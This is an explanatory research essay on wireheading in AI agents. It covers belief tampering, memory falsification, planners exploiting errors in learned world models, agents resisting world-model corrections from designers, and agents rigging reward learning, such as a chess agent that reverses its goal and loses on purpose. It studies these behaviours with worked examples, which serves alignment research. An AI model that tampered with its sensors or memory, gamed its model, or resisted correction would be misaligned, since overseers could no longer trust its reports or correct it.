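World-state utility bases the reward on what the agent believes, and an embedded agent keeps its beliefs in a memory that it may be able to alter. An agent that earns a point for every diamond it believes to be in the goal area could push diamonds there or change its memory so that it believes they are there. Everitt and Hutter call this belief tampering and discuss it in a section of the 2019 version of their paper. The worry also applies to the other two remedies, because an agent that judges plans by its current reward function needs beliefs about future states, and an agent that learns its reward needs beliefs about the reward parameters.

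### Scoring futures by present beliefs

According to Claim 11, none of the agents in the paper has an incentive to tamper with its beliefs. An action could make an agent later believe there are more diamonds, either by adding diamonds or by changing only the belief. But the agent chooses its action using its current beliefs, which the action cannot affect. It predicts that tampering with its beliefs would not add diamonds, so tampering does not make a plan look any better to it. Claim 12 applies this to world-state utility, where the reward function's input consists of the agent's beliefs. An agent with no incentive to corrupt its beliefs therefore has no incentive to corrupt that input.

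Everitt and Hutter compare the worry to the experience machine, a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974. The machine would make a person believe that the world is perfect. Somebody who judges the offer by how life will seem from inside has every reason to accept, but somebody who wants the world to go well has no reason to accept if they know beforehand that the machine will not bring this about. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* likens an agent that maximizes a reward signal to the person who would enter the machine, and an agent with a utility function over states of the world to the person who would stay out.

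Suppose the gridworld contains a device that can write to the agent's memory. If the agent gathers diamonds, the goal area will hold one, and the agent will later believe that it holds one. If the agent tampers with its memory, the goal area will stay empty, but the agent will later believe that it holds ten. An agent that scores the states it expects will gather, because one diamond is better than none. An agent will tamper if it scores the content of its later beliefs, because believing there are ten diamonds scores higher than believing there is one. Both agents make the same predictions, and the one that tampers knows when it chooses that its later belief will be false.

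The programs for these two agents are almost identical. The planner in the 2019 version infers the present state from its past actions and observations, then does roughly the following:

```
for each policy:
    simulate the states S[t+1], ..., S[m]
    value = R(S[t+1]) + ... + R(S[m])
choose the policy with the highest value
```

Everitt and Hutter explain in a footnote that a programmer would build an agent that wants to tamper with its beliefs by having the planner predict its own future "mental states", B, and reward those beliefs. The third line then sums R(B[t+1]) through R(B[m]). The simulation must also produce B, but a good world model of an embedded agent would do this anyway, since the agent's memory is part of the world. A programmer could easily make this change without noticing, because the running system only ever has access to its belief state, not the true state.

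Some existing agents receive rewards that depend on the state of their own world model. A curiosity reward, for example, rewards an agent when its model predicts badly, in the hope that surprises will lead it to learn. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), which studies agents that can tamper with internal rewards, describes an experiment in which researchers gave a curious agent a "noisy TV" and an action to change the channel. By changing the channel, the agent can get internal reward without making progress on the task, although agents in such settings sometimes still learn to collect the external reward. The curious agent does not falsify its memory, but it shows how an objective that refers to the agent's model can reward the agent for controlling what that model receives as input instead of acting on the world.

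Everitt and Hutter also tried to confirm Claim 11 with a causal influence diagram. Such a diagram already represents what an agent believes about its environment, so a node for the agent's beliefs would have to contain the diagram itself. To avoid this, they use a node for the information in the agent's memory at each step. This is normally a record of past states, actions and rewards, but an earlier action may have falsified it. The only path from the memory to a later reward runs through the agent's next action, so the agent can gain from its memory only by making it more informative. They say the diagram covers many types of belief tampering but not all. It seems to leave out, for instance, an action that keeps the record intact but damages how the agent draws conclusions from it.

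Claim 11 treats the planner and its world model as one agent, so it does not cover a planner that exploits its model's errors. Everitt and Hutter also warn that the question may be more subtle for agents that do not plan. Suppose such an agent computes its reward at each step from its beliefs at that step. If it once finds the memory device by chance and receives a reward of 10, ordinary reinforcement will teach it to go back, because the calculation includes no current prediction of the real diamonds.

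### Rewarding future belief states

The 2021 version of the paper has no separate section on belief tampering, and its reward function takes future belief states as input. This resembles the design that the 2019 footnote warned against, but whether it is the same depends on how the planner obtains those belief states. In the 2021 model, the agent's present world model computes each one from the previous belief state, the action just taken and the new observation. Each belief state is therefore based on the present model and the whole record of an imagined future, including any tampering. If the agent sticks a photograph to its lens in that imagined future, the computation accounts for this, and the next image does not produce a belief that diamonds have arrived.

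The answer in the memory device example therefore differs across four objectives, even though each could be described as rewarding the agent's beliefs about diamonds.

| What the agent scores | Gather the diamond | Tamper with the memory |
|---|---|---|
| The diamonds it now expects to be there | 1 | 0 |
| The diamonds its later memory will contain | 1 | 10 |
| The diamonds today's model would infer from the full record | 1 | 0 |
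| The diamonds today's model would infer from a record without the tampering | 1 | up to 10 |

The 2021 model does not include the memory device itself. In its combined diagram, the world can change the agent's world model from one step to the next. But the belief state is calculated, and the world can affect it only through observations, not by overwriting it directly.

False images are a different matter, because the combined diagram has a path from the agent's action to the condition of the camera, then to the image, the belief state and the score. The proof from a missing path, which rules out a gain from spoiling the camera when the scores depend on the state itself, is therefore not available. A property of Bayes' rule can take its place. Just as an agent cannot plan to shift its average belief about the intended reward, it cannot plan to shift its average belief about the state of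 the world away from what it now predicts:

E[ P(Sᵢ = s | record up to step i) ] = P(Sᵢ = s | record now, plan).

If the score of a belief state is the average reward over the states possible under it, a plan has the same expected score whether the agent scores belief states or the states themselves. The 2019 and 2021 objectives then rank all plans in the same order. Hibbard's formula for model-based utility has this form. It multiplies the utility of each possible history of the model's internal states by the probability that the model assigns to that history, given the agent's actions and observations, and adds up the results.

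The equivalence fails if the reward function does something other than average over the agent's beliefs. Suppose the diamond is in the goal area with probability 0.45, and the reward function returns 1 if the belief state assigns this a probability of at least 0.9, and 0 otherwise. With a clear camera, the agent sees whether the diamond is there, so its expected reward is 0.45. Now suppose the agent can smear the lens so that the image always shows a diamond when there is one, and shows one 1/11 of the time when there is none. The image then shows a diamond with probability 0.45 + 0.55/11 = 0.5. When it does, the correct belief is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, so the reward is 1. Smearing the lens therefore raises the agent's expected reward from 0.45 to 0.5.

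This agent forgets nothing, applies Bayes' rule correctly and accounts for the smear. It gains because the reward function gives as much reward for 90% confidence as for certainty. Everitt and Hutter suggest that a reward function might reward the agent only when it is clear that the agent has completed the task, which gives the agent a reason to make its success visible. Such a rule needs a threshold, and any threshold below certainty lets the agent gain from a well-chosen smear. A designer can avoid the problem by having the reward function average over the possible states, but the agent then loses the extra incentive to make success visible.

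Planning with belief states also does not protect an agent that still maximizes an ordinary reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) analyzes an agent that picks the best action for each belief state and can take an action called REWIRE, which sets every later reward to the same value. Under the paper's assumptions, a plan with this action beats every plan without it. The same holds if the agent plans from its whole history instead of a belief state. In this model the agent uses its beliefs to find reward, but they do not determine what counts as reward, so perfect beliefs only make the tampering more reliable.

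*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) sets a stricter standard, concluding that preventing wireheading requires architectures in which agents neither control nor can gain control of their reward signals. An agent with belief-based rewards cannot meet this standard literally, because it computes the reward function's input itself, so it has to rely on how it scores plans to avoid wireheading.

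### A memory that forgets the tampering

A belief state summarizes the agent's history, and in practice it leaves some things out. Everitt and Hutter allow the belief state to be the internal state of a recurrent neural network, which carries a fixed number of values from one step to the next. If such a network loses the fact that the agent tampered, the later belief states in a simulated future will lack it too. The agent can choose such a future without aiming to forget anything, as long as its planner gives that future a high score.

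Suppose the belief state retains the last 20 steps of a 100-step episode, and the agent starts by gluing a photograph of ten diamonds over its lens. For 20 steps the record still contains the gluing, so the agent counts no diamonds. For the other 80 steps it contains only the images. If the model assigns probability p to the images being genuine, the agent counts 10p diamonds per step, or 800p in total. Gathering the one real diamond brings about 100, so the photograph brings more if p exceeds one eighth. An agent that knows there is only one diamond would not believe in ten, but it might believe a photograph of one. That would bring at most 80, which is more than the real diamond brings only if gathering it takes more than 20 steps.

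An agent that scores expected states cannot gain by corrupting its own beliefs. Its simulation tracks the diamond separately from the images, so the photograph scores 0 at all 100 steps, no matter how little the agent will remember. Forgetting can still make its later decisions worse, but it cannot raise the score the agent gives the plan beforehand. This is a strong reason to prefer the 2019 objective when the world model has a separate variable for the diamond, which a network that has learned only to predict images does not.

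Whether the network keeps track of the real diamonds depends on what it has to predict. Everitt and Hutter point out that training a model to predict future observations encourages it to represent progress on the task only if some possible future observation would reveal that progress. In their gridworld, the agent can clear its view again after it has added fake diamonds. Later images may therefore show the true positions, so the network must remember them to predict well. If the photograph is glued on permanently, every later image will show it, and the network can predict perfectly without any trace of what lies behind it. The agent's belief state is thus most likely to lose track of tampering that the agent cannot undo.

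Orseau and Ring show in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* that even an agent with unlimited computing power cannot always tell that the environment has altered its memory. The agent can tell if the record contains actions that it would never have chosen, but deletions can escape this test. In their proof, the environment lets the record grow by a fixed number of steps, cuts off half of the new part, changes the last observation that remains and starts again. Every action still in the record is one that the agent would have chosen after what precedes it, so the record looks genuine no matter how often this happens.

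A reliable clock would expose the missing steps. Even so, Orseau and Ring argue, without a full proof, that some environments could falsify a reward-maximizing agent's memory indefinitely. Such an agent can settle into behavior so regular that the environment can forge a record of it. A knowledge-seeking agent is harder to fool because nobody can consistently predict its actions. They argue that the environment can alter this agent's memory only a finite number of times before the agent can tell. They doubt that encryption would help in general, because the agent can encrypt its record only if the environment lets it write to its own memory.

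An agent can suspect a deletion even if it cannot detect one. If its world model includes the fact that agents like it glue photographs over lenses, it should distrust an image of ten diamonds even without remembering the glue. This lowers p in the example, which reduces the gain from tampering. Orseau and Ring define such an agent, which considers how likely each possible environment is to have produced the memory it now finds. However, their formula assigns utility to the memory state itself, so the agent would still gain from steering the environment into writing high-utility memories, even though it would reason correctly about its past.

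### When the world model changes

A belief-based reward function also has to interpret the belief state, which a new world model may encode differently. In Everitt and Hutter's example, an agent is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 and not in state 2. One world model encodes this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If state 1 means the diamond is in the goal area, and the reward function returns the first number, then having the diamond inside scores 0.9 under the old model. Under the new model, having it inside scores 0.1 and having it outside scores 0.9. The agent therefore pushes the diamond out again, even though neither the reward function nor anything in the world had changed. Tampering could cause this, but so could ordinary further training of the model.

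A change-considering agent predicts such a reversal. It scores the future using the belief states of its present model, and by that measure a later self with the new encoding will pursue the opposite of its present objective. Everitt and Hutter claim (Claim 8) that this agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its world model. The path in the diagram runs from the agent's action to its next world model, then to its next action, and then to a later belief state and its score under the present model. The claim assumes that the reward function stays fixed and that the world model is private. If the reward function can change too, the agent could also protect its objective by pairing each new model with a matching reward function.

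The agent may resist a real improvement for the same reason. Suppose its present model mistakes two lumps of glass for diamonds. With one real diamond and both lumps in the goal area, it expects to score 3 per step. Its designers offer an updated model that can recognize glass. After the update, the agent would bring in only the real diamond, worth 1 per step under its present model. The change-considering agent therefore sees the correction as a loss of 2 per step and has a reason to avoid it. It would welcome the update only if its present model already allowed that some apparent diamonds might be glass and treated the new model as evidence about which ones are.

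This adds a condition to the older result on self-modification, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) sums up as a proof of safety for agents that judge the future by their current utility function. With belief-based rewards, the utility of a future depends on both the reward function and the model that supplies its input. An agent that applied its current reward function to the belief states of its future model could gain by choosing a model whose belief states earn more reward. In the example with two numbers, an agent that finds it easier to leave the diamond outside could switch to the reversed encoding and score 0.9 for doing nothing. To prevent this, the agent has to evaluate its plans with both its current reward function and its current world model.

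A change-ignoring agent does this and does not resist updates. Claim 9 is that such an agent has no instrumental goal to influence its future world models, given the two assumptions of Claim 8 and provided that it also plans as if its later self will draw no information from those models. But the updates it accepts can still be unsafe. If the designers install the reversed encoding and leave the reward function alone, the agent accepts the update and then carries the diamond out of the goal area.

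Designers who retrain a world model therefore have to adapt the reward function each time. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a way to make this easier, in which the utility function consists of procedures that the designers apply to whatever model the agent has learned. A procedure that searches any model for diamonds would find them under either encoding, and the designers could run it again after each update. It would not settle the disagreement about the glass, because there the old and new models differ in what they represent, not just in how they encode it.

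### Utility functions that endorse delusion

Even an agent that scores expected states, with accurate beliefs and a stable world model, can want to delude itself if its utility function rewards the delusion. An appendix to *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* gives the condition that excludes this. It splits each state s into the self-delusion function d, which turns the inner reward into the reward the agent observes, and an inner state š, which comprises everything else, such as the position on a chessboard. A utility function is "inner state based" if it gives the same value to any two states that differ only in d. For an agent with such a function, Theorem 22 gives the value of an action a as

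V(a) = Σ B(š | a) u(š),

where the sum runs over all inner states and B(š | a) is the probability that the agent assigns to š if it takes the action.

The proof starts from the definition of an action's value as the average utility of the complete states that may follow. Because u ignores the self-delusion, each complete state has the same utility as its inner state. Adding up the probabilities of all the complete states that share an inner state then removes d from the formula. Two actions that lead to the same chess positions with the same probabilities therefore have the same value, whatever they do to the sensors. The theorem covers a single action, for which self-delusion in itself brings neither a gain nor a penalty.

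The appendix shows with a counterexample that the theorem needs its assumption. Let u′ be an ordinary utility function for chess, with 1 for a win and -1 for a loss, and define

u(s) = d(u′(s)).

This function depends only on the state of the world, but that state includes the condition of the sensor, and the function assigns utility according to what the sensor would report. If the agent plays without tampering and wins half its games and loses the others, its average utility is 0. If it fixes the sensor at 1, every state has utility 1, including those in which the agent knows it has lost. A designer who defines utility over states of the world must therefore also make sure that it doesn't depend on the condition of the sensor.

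For an embedded agent, that part includes the memory. If we take the memory out of the inner state along with the sensor, the same three steps prove that an agent whose utility function ignores both gains nothing by falsifying either. The belief-tampering agent from the 2019 footnote is then a second counterexample, since its utility function rewards what is in its memory. Ignoring the sensor and memory is easy when the task concerns diamonds and harder when it concerns information. Suppose a user wants the agent's own database to hold an accurate inventory of the diamonds. The utility function now has to refer to the database, and the agent could make the inventory match perfectly by throwing away diamonds it has failed to record.

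An agent that learns its utility function may come across the counterexample by itself. The function d(u′(s)) agrees with every reward the agent will ever observe, with or without self-delusion, so no observation can rule it out. Suppose a chess agent assigns a probability of 20% to this function and 80% to the true utility function, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. As long as the sensor works, both functions predict the same rewards, so playing more games does not change these probabilities. If the agent wins half its games, playing without tampering has an expected utility of 0.5. Playing equally well with the sensor fixed at 1 has an expected utility of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The appendix suggests that such functions may have too little prior probability to matter. That seems plausible if tampering takes effort, but if it takes none, even a small probability gives tampering the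 higher expected utility.

The appendix also has an approximate version of the theorem, for utility functions that depend on the self-delusion by at most ε. The value of an action then differs by at most ε from what it would be if the sensors worked properly. One way to keep ε low is to describe the state as a long string of bits, score every short stretch by the same rule and add up the scores, so that the sensor's condition can affect only a few stretches. If each stretch scores between 0 and 1 and the sensor's condition can affect ten of them, delusion can add at most 10. That is little for an agent whose work affects thousands of stretches, but it is ten times the single point that another agent could get by bringing in its one diamond.

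## How a planner exploits errors in its learned world model

The argument that an agent gains nothing by corrupting its beliefs applies to the planner and its world model together, but not to the planner alone. The model scores each plan, and a plan that scores well because of a mistake in the model beats one that would actually work. Everitt and Hutter call this cheating the world model.

Suppose the gridworld agent learned its model from a few hundred random moves, and the model wrongly predicts that a diamond pushed into one corner of the goal area turns into two. A planner that compares every plan will choose the one that uses this corner, because it scores 2 per step instead of the 1 for ordinary delivery. The remedies do not help, because the agent already uses its current reward parameters, scores predicted states instead of camera images, and has a correct reward function.

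### Why the plan with the highest score is overrated

A planner that picks the plan with the highest estimated value can overrate its choice on average, even if its model's errors don't favor any particular plan. Suppose two plans are each worth 100 points, and the model's estimate of each is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 too low, independently of the other. Both estimates are 90 in one case out of four. In the other three cases, at least one estimate is 110, so the planner picks a plan rated at 110. The chosen plan's estimate therefore averages 105, even though the model's estimate of each plan is correct on average.

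The gap widens as the planner compares more plans. In the table, every plan is worth 100 points, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10.

| Number of plans | Average of the highest estimate | True value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 105.6 | 100 |
| 10 | 115.4 | 100 |
| 100 | 125.1 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 132.4 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 138.5 | 100 |

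This effect is called the optimizer's curse. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) put the overestimate for N such plans at about σ√(2 log N), where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. They note that an error shared by all plans does not affect which one the planner chooses, so σ measures only the part of the error that differs between plans.

In the table, the planner loses nothing because all the plans are equally good. It does lose when the model is less reliable about some plans than others, which is normal for a model that predicts well near its training data and worse elsewhere. Suppose a familiar plan is worth 100 points and the model estimates it accurately, while unfamiliar plans are worth only 50 and their estimates have a standard deviation of 20. If the planner considers ten unfamiliar plans, their highest estimate averages about 81, so the planner usually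 picks the familiar plan. If it uses the same model to consider a thousand, the highest estimate averages about 115, so the planner almost always picks a plan worth half as much.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, it is essentially impossible to build an imperfect model that never ranks two policies in the wrong order. If the set of policies includes every small variation on some policy, a model is exploitable in this way unless it ranks them all correctly or rates them all the same. Restricting the set to nearly optimal policies does not prevent this. However, the theorem shows only that a misranked pair exists, and the difference in value between the two policies may be tiny.

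The same paper calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before large misrankings become possible. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, let δ be the largest share of next-state probability that the model misplaces, and let ε be the misranking the designer will tolerate. The model and reality cannot disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε each as long as the effective planning horizon is at most

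H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With ε = 1 and δ = 1%, H is 11 steps. To reach 101 steps, the designer has to reduce δ to 0.01%, so planning about nine times as far requires a model a hundred times as accurate.

### Ha and Schmidhuber's fireballs

The best-known example comes from *World Models* (2018) by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. They used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. They recorded 10,000 games played with random actions and trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. An evolutionary algorithm then trained a small controller entirely inside this model before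 the controller played the real game.

In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the modeled monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither works in the real game. The controller could also read the internal state of the predicting network. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

To counter this, they used a temperature setting, which controls how randomly the model draws the next frame from its predicted distribution. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games.

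| Temperature | Average score inside the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moves at random survives 210 steps in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. Raising the temperature adds randomness, which makes any one error harder to rely on, but too much randomness makes the model too difficult to learn from. Training fails for a different reason at the lowest temperature, 0.10, where the model's monsters never fire, whatever the controller does. Every policy then gets about the same score, and the controller does not have to find a trick. The disappearing fireballs are a clearer case of exploitation, because the search found the movements that the model got wrong.

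### Experiments from 2026

Newer experiments separate the effect of search from that of a poor model. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) kept the world model fixed and varied how long the planner searched. The planner steers a simulated four-legged robot through a maze towards a goal image, improving its actions step by step to reduce the predicted distance from the goal. From 720 saved states, they executed the plans it had reached after 0, 10, 30 and 90 steps. The real error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten steps, then was 22.8 after 30 and 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling, so the gap between the two grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

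The same model could still judge plans from other sources. When Liu and colleagues gave it eight recorded action sequences, it picked the best one 27% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. Among eight plans produced by the long search, it picked the best one 12% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, because the search had gathered plans whose scores no longer indicated their quality.

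Jia and colleagues show that a planner can fail without exploiting an error in its model. Whenever a planner failed on a short task with a known solution, they checked how the model scored that solution. In a block-pushing task, the known solution scored higher than everything the planner had tried in 29 of 34 failures with one model and 23 of 28 with another, so in those cases the planner needed more search. In Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the known solution never scored highest. The planner's measure of success ranked a success above a failure 94% of the time when applied to real outcomes, but only 54% of the time, close to chance, when applied to predicted outcomes. On 168 new Metaworld tasks, averaging the 30 closest demonstrations without the model solved 127, while using the model to choose among demonstrations solved at most 87.

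A planner can also be overoptimistic without exploiting errors in its model. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares several planners on a simulated navigation task. All of them predicted about 2 points more than they received, and the gap ranged from 2.05 to 2.19 at the shortest planning horizon. The paper attributes this gap to how it fits its value estimates, and finds no evidence that its combined gradient-and-sampling planner exploits the model more than sampling does. A constant gap is weaker evidence of exploitation than one that grows as the search continues.

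A policy trained inside a learned model can exploit the model's errors, just as a planner can. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained language agents to serve a user simulated by another language model. The agent trained with the simulator at a temperature of 0.1 earned higher training rewards than the one trained with it at 1.0, but did worse when a different model played the user. Its gains came partly from phrasings that drew favorable replies from that particular simulator. Imperfect simulators can still be good training environments. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports a score of 50.3% for search agents trained in a simulation with deliberately added difficulties, compared with 45.6% for agents trained on a live search engine.

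### Whether exploitation only makes the agent ineffective

Everitt and Hutter think that exploiting errors in the world model may be more benign than other problems they study, because it usually leaves the agent ineffective. For example, an agent that wrongly expects fireballs to disappear gets hit by them, whereas one that has rewritten its reward function still pursues its goals effectively.

Most of the evidence is consistent with a planner exploiting errors in its learned world model. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) rebuilt a published simulator of the four-legged robot ANYmal D and trained walking policies inside it. Policies from three rebuilt versions earned imagined returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, while a policy from the original simulator earned 2.07. In a separate physics simulation, the three policies with higher imagined returns fell in all of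 their 80 episodes, while the policy from the original simulator fell in 10% of its episodes. The training data contained no falls, and at most 0.2% of imagined episodes in the rebuilt simulators ended in a fall. Singh did not test any of this on a physical robot.

An ineffective agent can still do harm, as a falling robot might. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) mentions a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and kept driving. This model error had serious consequences, but the planner had not sought it out.

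More seriously, the reply assumes an error about how things move. The agent can usually see when such an error makes its plan fail, but it may not notice an error about whether the task is finished. *DreamTrue* (2026) gave video world models 240 action sequences from robot policies and compared the predicted outcomes with those in a simulator. The baseline model often showed a completed task after the robot had failed to grasp the object. Further training reduced the average error in predicted success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points. An agent that plans with the baseline model could move its arm well and still have no reason to try again after a failed grasp.

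In the gridworld, the corresponding error is a model that counts a photograph of a diamond as a diamond, even when the plan includes taping up the photograph. The planner then chooses to cover the camera, and the model's belief state includes the diamond at every step. World-state utility was supposed to remove the agent's reason to do this, and with an accurate model it would. The agent is still good at moving around, finding tape and keeping people away from the lens, so a planning mistake of this kind is also dangerous tampering.

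### Penalties, ensembles and fresh data

The usual defense is to subtract a penalty from a plan's score where the model is uncertain. To estimate the uncertainty, designers often train an ensemble, a set of models that learn from the same data but start from different random settings, and measure how much the models disagree. They tend to disagree more where data is scarce. In the example with unfamiliar plans, a penalty of one standard deviation lowers the highest of a thousand estimates from about 115 to 95, so the planner again chooses the familiar plan worth 100. But if it searches ten thousand unfamiliar plans, the highest estimate averages about 127, or 107 after the penalty. A fixed penalty large enough for one planner may therefore be too small for one that searches more plans.

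The penalty also depends on how well the ensemble's disagreement measures its errors. In Singh's audit, disagreement ranked predictions by error well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps, but it underestimated the size of the errors. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, when a well-calibrated estimate would cover 68%. A penalty can also be too strong. In a simulator trained on 6 million steps of physics data, one policy learned to end each imagined episode after a single step because the penalty for continuing outweighed any reward for walking. Singh traces part of this result to mistakes in the simulator's design. Disagreement also cannot reveal an error that all the models share. If none of them was trained on photographs of diamonds, they may all classify such a photograph as a real diamond.

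A designer can instead keep the search close to actions that appear in the data. Liu and colleagues used a network to propose plans resembling recorded ones and the world model only to choose among them. Choosing among 100 proposals gave a real error of 20.2, lower than the long search reached at any point they tested. *Back on Track* (2026), which uses a similar method for robots, notes that the method reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it. The agent also misses good plans that nobody has recorded.

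Fresh data from the real environment can correct the world model's errors directly. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, a system that trains robot policies inside a video model and feeds each updated policy's behavior back into that model. It does this because a fixed simulator fails most often in states that only the updated policy visits. More data or better average accuracy is not enough if those states are missed. When Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the original simulator on new physics data, all predicted better one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed to walk.

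Real trials can be expensive or dangerous, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models on judgments about which of two imagined sequences looked more realistic. A model trained from scratch needed around a million judgments to match one trained on 1,000 real transitions. When they instead sought judgments where an existing model was uncertain, 1,600 raised its accuracy on 10-by-10 mazes from 87.6% to 97.2%. They measured prediction error and uncertainty, so it remains unclear whether a planner could still find a mistake to exploit in the remaining 3%.

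In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) train agents that write research code, using a language model to predict how well each solution would score. They split the model's prediction error into random noise and a systematic bias of at most B. When training relies on the predictions alone, their bound on the agent's final shortfall contains a term proportional to B² that more training cannot remove. To reduce this term, they run about 10% of the solutions and fit a curve that converts predicted scores into true ones. The curve can only rise or stay level, so it can correct scores that are generally too high, but it cannot reverse the order of two solutions that the model ranks wrongly. The results of the real runs are also used directly in training, with more weight when the corrected predictions are poor.

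### When the agent supplies its model's training data

In the experiments by Liu, Jia and Singh, the world model stayed fixed while the planner or policy searched it. The agent could exploit the model's errors, but its behavior could not create or preserve them. When the model learns from what the agent does, the agent's behavior can also create or preserve errors.

The simplest arrangement, retraining the model on the agent's real experience, tends to correct errors that make a plan look better than it is. Ha and Schmidhuber describe a loop in which the agent acts in the real environment, the model learns from the results, the controller trains in the improved model, and the cycle repeats. If the model wrongly predicts that the corner doubles diamonds, the agent goes there and sees one diamond, and the next version of the model predicts one. Underrated plans last longer because the agent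 doesn't try them. An overrated plan survives only if the agent's observations don't contradict it, as when a photograph stays glued to the camera lens.

A planner that considers only its current model has no reason to interfere with this loop. A change-considering planner may have a reason to avoid observations that would trigger an update, just as it may resist an update from its designers. To do so, it would have to represent its own model's training, which none of the planners in these experiments appears to do.

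Training can create the same pressure without any such foresight. Suppose a policy acts in the real gridworld for two rounds, and the world model, which is retrained between rounds, awards points based on its estimate of where the diamonds are. It wrongly awards 3 points for a diamond pushed behind a screen, while a delivered diamond earns 1. If the agent looks behind the screen at the end of the first round, retraining corrects the error, and the agent delivers the diamond in the second round.

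| Policy | Points in round 1 | Points in round 2 | Diamonds really delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the diamond in both rounds | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Push it behind the screen, then look | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Push it behind the screen and never look | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If the training algorithm adds up the points from both rounds, it favors the policy that never looks. That policy preserves an error that raises its score by withholding the data that would correct the error, even if the policy represents neither the error nor the retraining. If the algorithm scores each round separately, looking and not looking score the same in the first round. Training then favors neither keeping the error nor exposing it, so the error may persist by chance. If the algorithm scores policies by the diamonds actually delivered, it favors the policy that looks.

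The pressure therefore depends on three features of the training setup: the agent's behavior determines what the model learns, the model's estimates determine the reward, and that reward is summed across model updates. Removing any one feature removes the pressure in this example. Training on short imagined sequences inside a temporarily fixed model lacks the last feature, even if the designers update the model between rounds. Selecting among long-lived agents by their own estimates of success would have all three.

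The easiest thing for designers to change is who chooses the data. In the method of Yang and colleagues, the training program decides which solutions to actually run, so an agent cannot keep an error from being corrected by avoiding the check. A gridworld designer could get the same protection by adding a second camera that looks behind the screen at random times, provided the agent cannot reach it.

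## How learning the reward can still be steered

An agent that learns its reward also chooses much of the data it learns from, since it decides whether, when and whom to ask. Uninfluenceable reward learning should make that choice harmless, but the guarantee depends on what the agent believes about its sources of feedback and on the user's wishes staying fixed while the agent works.

### Uninfluenceable and unriggable learning

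Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an agent that learns its reward function and pursues it at the same time. A history h is everything the agent did and observed in one episode. A learning process is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible reward functions R once the history is complete. The process is uninfluenceable if there is a fixed link from environments to reward functions such that

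P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that the agent considers possible. P(R | μ) is the link, and P(μ | h) is the agent's belief about which environment it is in. The agent's actions can change how much it finds out about μ, but they change neither μ nor the link.

Unriggability is a weaker property, requiring only that the agent cannot, on average, push its learning towards a reward function it would prefer. Each history has an average reward function, weighted by the probability of each candidate given that history. The process is unriggable if the expected value of this average is the same for every policy, from any point in the episode onwards. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent can still influence some unriggable processes.

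Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks one parent which career to follow and takes the answer as final. The banker reward function is easy to satisfy and yields 10, while the doctor reward function yields 1. The reward the child expects from asking either parent depends on what it believes about them.

| What the child believes | Ask the mother | Ask the father | The learning process is |
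|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 10 | 1 | riggable |

If the parents agree, the right career is a fact about the world, and either parent can report it. If the child knows that they disagree, it chooses its career by choosing which parent to ask. This influence is harder to see when all four combinations of answers are possible, because each parent says "banker" half the time and asking either one leaves the average unchanged. But in the world where the mother would say banker and the father doctor, a child who asks the mother becomes certain that it should be a banker, and a child who asks the father becomes certain that it should be a doctor, which no fixed rule assigning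 one career to each world can produce.

An agent can exploit this gap between the two properties. In another example from the same paper, a coin decides which side the agent plays in chess. The agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins, but before the coin lands, it can take an action that makes it rewarded if the other side wins instead. The two possible reward functions still have a probability of one half each, so the process is unriggable. The agent takes the action anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

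Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, defined over a larger set of possible environments, with the same optimal behavior. For the chess agent, each environment in the larger set specifies how the coin would land both with and without the reversal. If it would show heads without the reversal and tails with it, the reward function is 1.5 times White's minus 0.5 times Black's. In the opposite case the weights are swapped, and if the coin would land the same way regardless, the reward function is the average of the two. The agent still reverses its goal and loses on purpose. An uninfluenceable process therefore ensures that the reward depends on facts about the environment, but the designer has to make sure that they are facts about what the user wants.

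### The parents in a gridworld

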